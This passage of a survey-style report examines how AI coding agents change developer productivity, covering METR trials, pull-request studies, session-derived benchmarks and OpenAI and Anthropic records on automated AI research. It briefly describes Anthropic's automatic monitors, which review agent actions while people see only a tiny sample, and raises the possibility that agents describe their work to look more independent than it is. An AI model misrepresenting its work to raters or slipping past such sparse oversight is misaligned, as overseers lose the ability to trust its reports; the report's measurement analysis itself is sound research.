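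Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a task that would take a person 50 minutes, but the developer spends 15 minutes on instructions and review and does something else in the meantime. The task takes 20% longer to finish but 70% less of the developer's time. Both figures are useful, but researchers have to specify which one participants should report. Developers who run several agents at once may find it hard to report either accurately.

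AI access can also change the quality of the work. Some developers said that their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they had AI. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work on tasks where they could use AI. The extra code could have been useful tests or padding. Blind review by maintainers, who already judge agents' pull requests in other studies, could show which it was.

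AI also changes what people choose to work on. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to measure the uplift:

- **On old tasks:** the original day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.
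- **On new tasks:** the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%.
- **In value:** if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 41%.

The uplift in value falls between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, as long as people know how much AI helps and choose their work accordingly. The gaps between the three measures grow as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". Someone who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of two days may report a huge speed-up, even if the project hardly needed the chart.

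METR's trials probably measured an uplift somewhere between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones, because developers chose their tasks without knowing whether they would have AI for them. This is another reason the results don't translate directly into a change in output.

### Six alternatives to the original design

METR has set out six other ways to study how AI affects developers. Some of the strengths and weaknesses below come from METR, and others follow from the designs.

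| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Participants are more likely to follow the rules and submit all their work | High cost, and a short period may not resemble normal work |
| Records of actual use | Large samples covering many kinds of work | No random assignment, so users may differ from non-users in other ways |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and able to cover things that are hard to time | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
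| Trials with fixed tasks | Participants can't hold back tasks | The tasks may be unlike the participants' own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Easy to repeat for each new model | No measure of the effect on people |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people may refuse to take part, and the results are less precise |

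Assigning whole developers at random, instead of tasks, can greatly reduce precision. Researchers can no longer compare each developer's tasks with AI to the same developer's tasks without it, so differences between developers add noise. Suppose developers' average task times have a standard deviation of 50% of the overall mean. With 57 developers split into two groups, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 26 percentage points, however many tasks each person completed. With that margin, neither of METR's estimates from the second trial would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

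Paying people more to work without AI also gets more expensive as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours without AI costs $3,000, but only $300 if AI cuts it to two hours. A cheaper first step would be to ask developers to list the tasks they withhold, with forecasts for each. These forecasts may be wrong, but they would show how much work is missing from the trial.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes comparing people who use one generation of AI with people who use the next, so that nobody has to give up AI. The post's estimated cost is about $10,000 per new model, for 50 tasks of about an hour each. If each of five generations cut the time needed for the same work by 15%, the total saving would be 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). But according to the post, people's tasks change between generations, and tasks suitable for such a test are often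 the ones AI companies train their models to do. The method is better for measuring the benefit of a new model than for estimating the total effect of AI.

### What other trials have found

Most of the older trials found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster, and a 2024 company trial that found a 21% speed-up. They object that the web server task was very basic and probably similar to a lot of training data. The participants could also see the tests their code had to pass, which is unusual in real work.

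A larger set of field experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Those with AI completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). These results are compatible with METR's first result, because METR's participants were experts in their own projects. But the experiments counted completed tasks instead of timing a fixed list of tasks, so part of the increase could come from smaller tasks.

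Borg (2025) tested whether people find code written with AI harder to change later. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, either with or without an AI assistant, and the median time was 30.7% lower for those with AI. The others then each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original author had used AI. This is reassuring about the assistants of that time, but today's agents write much more of the code themselves.

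In one trial, AI didn't clearly save time even on a small fixed task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, while the other group averaged 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. A trial that measures only speed would miss this difference in understanding, which may show up later when developers have to check an agent's work.

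These studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used only five.

### Trials of AI research

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of that year's trials to AI research. It tested whether agents help people reproduce published results. The team selected 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Five co-authors each tried to reproduce ten of the papers, five with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) and five without, for 50 sessions in total. Nobody worked on a paper they had seen during the selection.

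Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. For this kind of task, the trial therefore mostly measured how quickly an agent can work alone rather than with a person.

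The fixed list of papers prevented the selection problem in METR's second trial. But the participants also wrote the study. They had no independently verified results to check the reproductions against, so we know that the agent was faster but not whether its work was equally accurate. Reproducing a result is also only one part of research.

There is much less evidence about the rest of the work. In April, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) reported a lack of controlled evaluations of AI-assisted research. In November, *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) reported on twelve applied AI researchers who worked in three teams to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. They found AI useful for reviewing literature and carrying out specified plans, but had trouble checking and combining its output before the deadline. All three teams used AI, so the study can't show whether they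 would have done better or worse without it.

A trial of AI researchers doing their own work would be harder to run than METR's. A research project can take months, so each person could contribute only one or two, and finishing sooner isn't an improvement if the experiments are worse. A shadow evaluation with human controls would already need researchers who are new to the question. Evaluators could randomly choose which of them are allowed to use AI, then compare the two groups' grades to measure the effect on research quality as well as speed.

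## Records of AI coding tools in everyday use

Trials of AI tools have become harder to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Observational studies avoid this problem by using existing records, such as pull requests and logs of conversations with coding agents. These records can cover thousands of people over several years. But people chose when to start using AI and what to use it for, so researchers have to rule out other reasons for any change in output.

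### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of their use of Cursor and Claude Code. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

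That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while these colleagues go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more pull requests. The study's stricter model makes this comparison for all developers at once:

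log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β₁ × (uses AI) + β₂ × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

In this model, output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI and reaches 1.46 times the earlier level at the amount of use recorded in April 2026. Most of that gain comes from β₂, which is hard to interpret because productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

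The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 mostly reflects changes that affected everyone at the same time. Some may have had nothing to do with AI, while others, such as better AI models, clearly did. The strict model removes both kinds of change. He and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of better AI models from that of growing experience. When they pretended that a new AI model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

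Developers also don't seem to have split their work into more pull requests to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They were active on about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But larger changes don't prove that developers did more useful work. In METR's first trial, developers also wrote more code per task with AI, and Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that agent-assisted commits (recorded sets of code changes) on GitHub are larger than commits people write alone.

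Code review changed even more than coding did. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to change.

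The company had unusually good conditions for AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending. Average spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. METR's first trial, on large, mature projects, found no speed-up either. The researchers therefore treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

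### From commits to releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. They identified GitHub Copilot users from Microsoft's internal records and users of other tools from public traces, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

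The researchers matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier and had opened a pull request on the matching date. Using the previous year avoids a comparison group full of people who use AI without leaving a public trace. Requiring a pull request helps because people often try new tools just before a busy period, which would otherwise make the tool look more effective than it is. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI and found very small effects.

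The table shows average weekly activity after adopting all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as review.

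Part of the difference may come from averaging each developer's percentage change, which counts small contributors as much as large ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined output rose by only 11%. The analysis of releases also excludes everyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption. For OpenAI's Codex, this leaves 3,033 users, compared with 41,139 in the analysis of commits. People who regularly publish releases are probably more active than average, and AI also increased commits less among more active developers. Comparing commits and releases within this smaller group would show how much of the gap remains.

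The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where this problem doesn't arise. The number of new apps has grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any. This supports the view that much of the extra code has had little effect on users so far. The researchers couldn't determine whether the new apps are worse or just hard to find, and they didn't cover software that companies build for their own use.

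Other estimates vary widely. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Part of that difference may arise because people both use AI more and open more pull requests in busy weeks. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. According to their data page, this raised quarterly output by 3.6%. That figure covers people who use AI to very different degrees, so it isn't directly comparable with the gains of people who have just started using an agent.

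### What people ask agents to do

Conversation logs show what people use coding agents for, which commit counts can't show. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers chose to log their work with coding agents. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour. Requests for new code and for debugging each made up 12.1%, and 31.5% of prompts didn't fit any specific category.

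Existing benchmarks cover only part of what developers ask AI coding tools to do. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compares SWE-bench Pro with 4,782 sessions of software engineers who used JetBrains code editors. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks but well under half of the messages in sessions with at least three user messages. In the other messages, users asked the agent to plan, review, explain, restructure or run code.

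An AI judge gave 87.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat at least 50 points out of 100 for success. But users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, though the discarded share isn't a failure rate, because some of that code may have been useful as an experiment. With so many corrections and so much discarded code, evaluators can tell little from the finished code alone about how much work the user put into getting it.

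Anthropic (2026) estimated how success varies with task length as part of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. It had Claude rate a sample of conversations from November 2025. For business users of the programming interface, success fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, compared with about 19 hours for users of the chat service. METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, was about two hours.

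Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Users can divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes, and they tend to bring tasks they expect to succeed. This selection can greatly raise the recorded success rate. Suppose an agent could do 20 of 100 day-long tasks. If users delegate only 25 of them, including 15 that the agent can do, the recorded rate is 60% instead of 20%. Claude also judged its own conversations, often without knowing what the user did with the answer.

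### Merge rates and missing reviewers

Evaluators can measure the outcome of a public pull request without an AI judge by checking whether the project merged it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) lists merge rates for several agents on GitHub and, separately, how many merged changes had a human reviewer other than the author.

| Agent | Pull requests merged | Merged ones with a human reviewer |
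|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.1% | 38.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Cursor | 66.4% | 87.5% |
| Devin | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| Jules | 43.3% | 37.5% |

The two agents with the highest merge rates had few of their merged changes reviewed by anyone else. Many of these pull requests probably came from developers who merged their own agent's work, so a high merge rate may reflect how people use an agent more than the quality of its code. The review figures cover only 230 pull requests from one month, and the source doesn't include work on private projects or by agents that leave no trace.

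Checking whether a change is later reverted is a more demanding test than checking whether it was merged, but it misses faults that nobody notices. *Not All Agents Are Equal* followed merged changes for 90 days and found that some agents' changes were reverted much more often than others'. However, developers may give different agents different tasks, and neither merge rates nor revert rates can correct for this. Comparing two agents on real work requires giving them the same tasks.

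### From a recorded session to a test item

Recorded sessions can supply those tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* describes CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from SWE-chat. In one task, the agent works on a server that accepts connections only from addresses on a list. The list can contain single addresses and ranges. If it is empty, the server should admit everyone. The requirements and tests below are real, but the conversation is made up to show how each step works.

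1. Sample the sessions at random, including abandoned ones. In this session, a developer asks an agent to restrict access to a server and sends two more messages before committing the code.
2. Classify the task before deciding whether it is usable. This one is a new feature. If unusable sessions also have a label, it is possible to see later which kinds of work are missing from the test.
3. Find an outcome that a program can check. Here, the server should refuse a connection from an address outside the list and return the error code 403.
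4. Note each human intervention and what it was for. The second message asks for ranges as well as single addresses, which is a new requirement and belongs in the task description. The third points out that an empty list now blocks everyone. A new agent may not make this mistake, so the description states the correct behaviour without mentioning the error.
5. Restore the project to the last version before the work began, with the software it needs, and remove later versions that contain the answer. CropChat's makers searched the session logs for tools that the developer had used but the project's own files didn't list. They then checked that the project ran without internet access.
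6. Give the new model the description and the restored project, and run it several times. It sees neither the tests nor the original conversation.
7. Weight the result by how common this kind of task is in the full sample of sessions.

The tests need as much care as the task. In CropChat, one AI agent wrote tests for each task, while another wrote deliberately wrong solutions that each broke one requirement. In the server task, the wrong solution admitted everyone if the list of allowed addresses had no single addresses or no ranges, instead of only when it had neither, so a list containing only ranges blocked nobody. The first set of tests missed this because it only tried lists with both kinds of entry. The second set caught the error by trying an address outside the range on a list containing just one range.

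A second check looks for tests that are too strict. Another agent attempts the task without seeing the original solution, and the test writer reads its work and judges whether it meets the requirements. If this judgement differs from the test result, the test writer must revise the tests. This would expose a test that requires a particular function name, as in SWE-bench's pylint task.

For the last step, if wₖ is the share of real work of type k and pₖ is the model's success rate on it, the weighted score is

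score = Σ wₖpₖ

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of new features, 60% of bug fixes and 90% of explanations. On a test with equal numbers of features and fixes, it scores 45%. If real use consists of 20% features, 30% fixes and 50% explanations, its weighted score is 69%. An evaluator whose test contains no explanations can't calculate that score, and can only report a weighted score of 48% for the half of the work that the test covers.

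Weighting by number of sessions counts a two-minute question as much as a two-day project, which suits measuring how often an agent helps. Weighting by working time suits measuring how much work an agent could take over, since it gives most of the weight to long projects. Either way, the weights need regular updates because usage changes. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

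### Benchmarks from real sessions

CropChat's makers used the same method to build CropEnterprise from an internal company codebase. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also builds a benchmark from recorded sessions, but simulates the user by having a language model play the original developer.

| | CropChat | CropEnterprise | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions at the start | 5,851 | 375 | 11,260 |
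| Tasks at the end | 242 | 56 | 109 |
| Later requests from the user | Included in the task description | Included in the task description | Sent by a simulated user |
| Condition for success | Passes all hidden tests and an AI quality review | Same | AI judge awards at least 0.85 out of 1 |
| Best result | 39.3%, Kimi K3 in Codex | 20.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex | 63%, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The scores aren't comparable across benchmarks, because the tasks, models and conditions for success all differ. Terra was the only model tested on CropEnterprise.

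Across CropChat and CropEnterprise, 87.6% of tasks depend on something the user said after the first message. For 34 CropChat tasks that spanned several sessions, task descriptions written from the first message alone fully covered only 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for descriptions written from all relevant sessions. A benchmark that gives agents only the user's first message would therefore often grade them on requirements they never received.

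Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Kimi K3 in Codex solved 57.3% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 23.8% all three times. Its single-attempt score fell from 39.3% in Codex to 30.9% in Pi, another scaffold, partly because more runs hit the 45-minute limit.

The tests still misjudge many solutions. The makers had GPT-6 Astra check Terra's solutions to 30 tasks whose tests had needed revision. The original tests rejected 68% of the solutions Astra considered correct, and the revised tests rejected 34%. But the revised tests also accepted 24% of those Astra considered wrong, up from 8%. About 48% of Terra's solutions passed the revised tests, while Astra considered about 57% correct. These tasks were probably harder to test than the rest, so the error rates may be lower across the whole benchmark.

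Four engineers who had written the original code for CropEnterprise reviewed 28 of its tasks. They accepted every task description they reached and rated 84.6% an exact match. This is good evidence that the method can recover what developers wanted, but the engineers didn't review the tests. A CropChat task took under two hours of computer time to build on average, while a FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours of a developer's time. It would therefore be practical to have people check a sample of the tests.

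### Testing with a simulated user

SWE-Together gives the agent only the user's first request. After each agent turn, a simulated user reads a summary of what the agent has done and decides whether to speak. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask it to look at something outside the code. By default it stays silent. The simulated user has notes on what the original user wanted and when they stepped in, so it can send the same request earlier or later depending on the agent's progress.

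Wu and colleagues report how much correction each agent needed as well as how well it did:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a message that suggests doubt without saying anything is wrong. An agent that receives one correction and two nudges scores 1.4. Of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest average score per task (1.38) and MiniMax-2.7 had the highest (2.17). Across the seven, success rate and amount of correction had a correlation of −0.92. We would expect this, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The measure is most useful when two agents have similar success rates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 58% of runs and needed the same amount of correction (1.59), but GPT-5.5 took less than half as long.

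The count gives every correction the same weight, although one may take a few seconds to write and another may take an hour of debugging. Recording how long the original developers spent before each message would give a better estimate of their effort, as long as it excluded time spent on other things.

To test the simulator, Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The judges mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the messages look natural, but not that the real user would have said the same things to a different agent. Across the models, the simulator conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for. If the grader still checks for the rest, some agents may lose points for requests they never received.

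A more direct test would be to have real developers work with two agents on similar tasks, then check whether the simulator predicts which agent needs more correction. The original developers' code is also an imperfect standard. It passed on only 78% of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it, partly because the grading criteria included things that code can't show, such as answering a follow-up question.

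### What the records leave out

Privacy limits who can build such tests and who can check them. Session logs can contain passwords, customer data and unreleased code. Public datasets therefore rely on volunteers, and Baumann and colleagues describe their volunteers as early adopters. The benchmarks built from these datasets also overlap, since all of CropChat's tasks and 48 of SWE-Together's 109 tasks come from SWE-chat. Two repositories supply almost a third of CropChat. A company can build a more representative test from its own logs, but outsiders have to trust its results unless it lets independent engineers inspect a sample.

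Most sessions don't yield an outcome that a program can check. CropChat grouped its code changes and related sessions into 1,367 clusters of work and found no suitable task in 863 of them. It excluded small edits, documentation-only changes, and work that needed outside accounts or special hardware. SWE-Together kept fewer than 1% of its sessions. This selection leaves out almost all explanations, even though they are the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Experts could grade a sample of explanations, or researchers could test whether people who read one can then change the code correctly.

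Both benchmarks also define success by a finished piece of work, so they leave out tasks that the developer and the agent gave up on. A better model may make the most difference on those tasks. Abandoned sessions that go unrecorded can also distort estimates of success. The average success rating in SWE-chat is 73 out of 100, but it would be 59 if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and scored zero.

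Logs of AI use leave out the work that people never give to AI. Researchers could find this work by sampling a team's working hours instead of its AI sessions, for example by asking developers at random times what they are doing, whether they are using AI, and if not, why not. They could then turn some of the work people do without AI into test items and have agents attempt it. In a team of AI researchers, the sample would include choosing experiments and watching training runs, which may not appear in a record of code changes.

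## What AI companies record about their own research

Most of the research behind the strongest AI systems takes place inside a few companies. Outsiders see the finished models and some papers, but not the failed experiments or the meetings where people decide what to try next. According to CSET, some observers take the growing use of AI in this research as evidence that fully automated AI research is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Company records could help settle which view is right, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from theirs in September 2026.

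### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company adds up the time its coding agents spend running, converts it into eight-hour days and compares it with the time people work. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total.

One agent per researcher, running day and night, would nearly account for this figure, since 3.1 workdays is only 24.8 hours. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. Running time also counts an hour of repeating a failed command the same as an hour of finding a serious bug. But agents usually work faster than people, so a productive agent-hour can replace more than an hour of human work. The ratio is good evidence that researchers use agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much research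 the agents do.

Use also varies a lot between people. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. The software company that set out to double its output spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in a month. OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records miss some agent use.

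OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Their use of the coding agent Codex and the available computing power both grew over the same period, and either could explain the rise.

Extra computing power is less likely to explain the fall in requests for technical help. OpenAI researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Several teams also saw fewer people at the office hours they held to help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers probably now take many of these questions to agents, which also saves time for the colleagues who used to answer them.

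### What OpenAI's agents do and how often they succeed

Epoch AI suggested that companies could use its task list to classify their usage logs. OpenAI did this by sorting the tokens its coding agents produced into the list's six phases. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of runs have since grown notably, while high-level planning is still a very small share of the output.

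A plan takes much less text than the code that carries it out, so the small share for planning doesn't show that people do nearly all of it. Suppose a project needs 2 million tokens of code and 10,000 tokens of planning. If agents write all the code, planning makes up about 0.5% of their output when they do all the planning and about 0.25% when they do half. To find out who plans, OpenAI could ask who made the main decisions in a random sample of projects.

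OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the result a lot. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50/70, or 71%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 80%. OpenAI could narrow this range by asking the researchers about some of the uncertain cases.

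The success rate also includes tasks where people helped. For tasks of four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successes. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The time people spent on each intervention would be more informative, as it would be for the corrections counted in SWE-Together.

Anthropic defines success more strictly than OpenAI does. It counts one of its own coding sessions as a success only if an AI judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. We can't compare the two companies' success rates directly, because a task that OpenAI counts as a success may be one that Anthropic counts as a failure.

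### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers who does the research, how the company monitors its agents and where its computing power goes. To measure who does the research, Anthropic built an index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic rates the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, using its own models for much of the rating.

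According to Mint, 26% of the work was at level 4 on the index in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. No area reached level 5, which is full autonomy.

An AI rater that overestimates the role of AI could inflate these figures. Suppose 20% of the work is really at level 4 and 70% at level 3. If the rater mistakes a tenth of the level-3 work for level 4, the index will be 27%. But a constant error rate of this size probably can't explain the rise since February. If half the work was at level 3 in February, the error alone would have put that month's figure at 5%, well above the one reported. The error rate may have grown, however, if agents now describe their work in ways that make it look more independent.

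An index of AI's share of research also depends on which records it counts. Giving every document the same weight can exaggerate the agents' share, because an agent can leave a long written trail while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking may leave one message. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work.

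Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran day and night, they would produce 90,000 agent-workdays a day. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, that would require about 29,000 people, far more than Anthropic's research and engineering staff. Anthropic may use many more agents per person, but the companies may also count agents differently. For example, one may include agents waiting for an experiment to finish.

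With this many agents, people can check only a tiny part of what they do. An automatic monitor reviews every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. The system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review roughly one in every 1 to 2 million. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so we can't judge the quality of the research from a low rate of blocked actions.

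### Replaying researchers' decisions

The index measures how much work agents take on, but not whether they would choose the right work. To test this judgement, Anthropic replayed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back before the session returned to a useful path.

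Several Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. A separate Claude model, with access to how the real session turned out, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. To estimate the best possible result, Anthropic also had a model write an ideal next step with access to the whole session.

Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66), and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% (about 83). If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 13-point rise is about 1 to 25 points. The uncertainty may be somewhat smaller because both models faced the same moments.

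The result is reasonable evidence that newer models give better advice when a project is going wrong. It is much weaker evidence that they have better judgement than researchers, because the sample contains only detours. Suppose researchers make 1,000 decisions and 100 of them lead to detours. A model could suggest something better in 64 of those 100 cases and still do more harm than good overall, if it would have chosen worse in 10% of the other 900 cases, which is 90 decisions.

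The judge also had evidence that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it stayed hidden. The judge may also favor suggestions written in the style of a Claude model.

The choice of sessions may affect the comparison between models. The researchers were working with a Claude model when they took these detours, so the sample contains cases where that model failed to prevent a detour. If that model was Opus 4.5 in some sessions, the test would disadvantage it relative to later models.

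A better test would sample decisions at random, including good ones, and have researchers from other teams compare the options without knowing which came from AI. For a smaller sample, Anthropic could save the state of the project and try both options. This would be practical for a quick debugging step, but much less so for a choice between two large training runs.

### Why faster work may not double the pace of progress

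Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress attributable to AI. The company's figures on its own staff can seem to conflict with this finding. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

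But an increase in code can overstate the increase in output or research progress. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the staff's estimate. On GitHub, agents likewise increased commits much more than releases. Some of the extra work at Anthropic is also work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as clearing up old problems. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but that doesn't mean they advanced AI research by four years.

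The automation index is also compatible with less than a doubling of research speed. Suppose its percentages were shares of the working time that research used to take. If the 26% at level 4 now took no time, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To reach a doubling, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, but the index doesn't measure it, because work at level 3 may be much faster, slightly faster or no faster than before.

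A real doubling would also be hard to detect quickly. Suppose researchers normally find enough improvements each year to cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third. At double the pace, they would cut it to a ninth. After three months, the gain would be only 1.3-fold at the normal pace and 1.7-fold at double the pace, and a single good idea could account for the difference. AI led almost none of Anthropic's work in February, so by August there had been little time for a lasting change to show up in finished models. Growth in computing power and staff also makes it harder to attribute any change to AI.

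In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reaches a similar view from outside the companies. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress a lot. Even a speedup short of a doubling can matter, since at 1.5 times the normal pace, two years would bring three years' worth of progress.

Progress could also double while people still supervised everything. Suppose AI led 60% of the work, supervising it took a tenth of the time people used to spend doing it, and the other 40% went no faster. Research would then be 1 / (0.40 + 0.06) = 2.2 times as fast, even with no work at level 5. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The lack of level-5 work in the index is therefore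 only weak reassurance about the pace of progress.

### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. They include familiar measures, such as benchmarks and staff surveys, and others that would draw on records only the companies have.

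| Metric | How to measure it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
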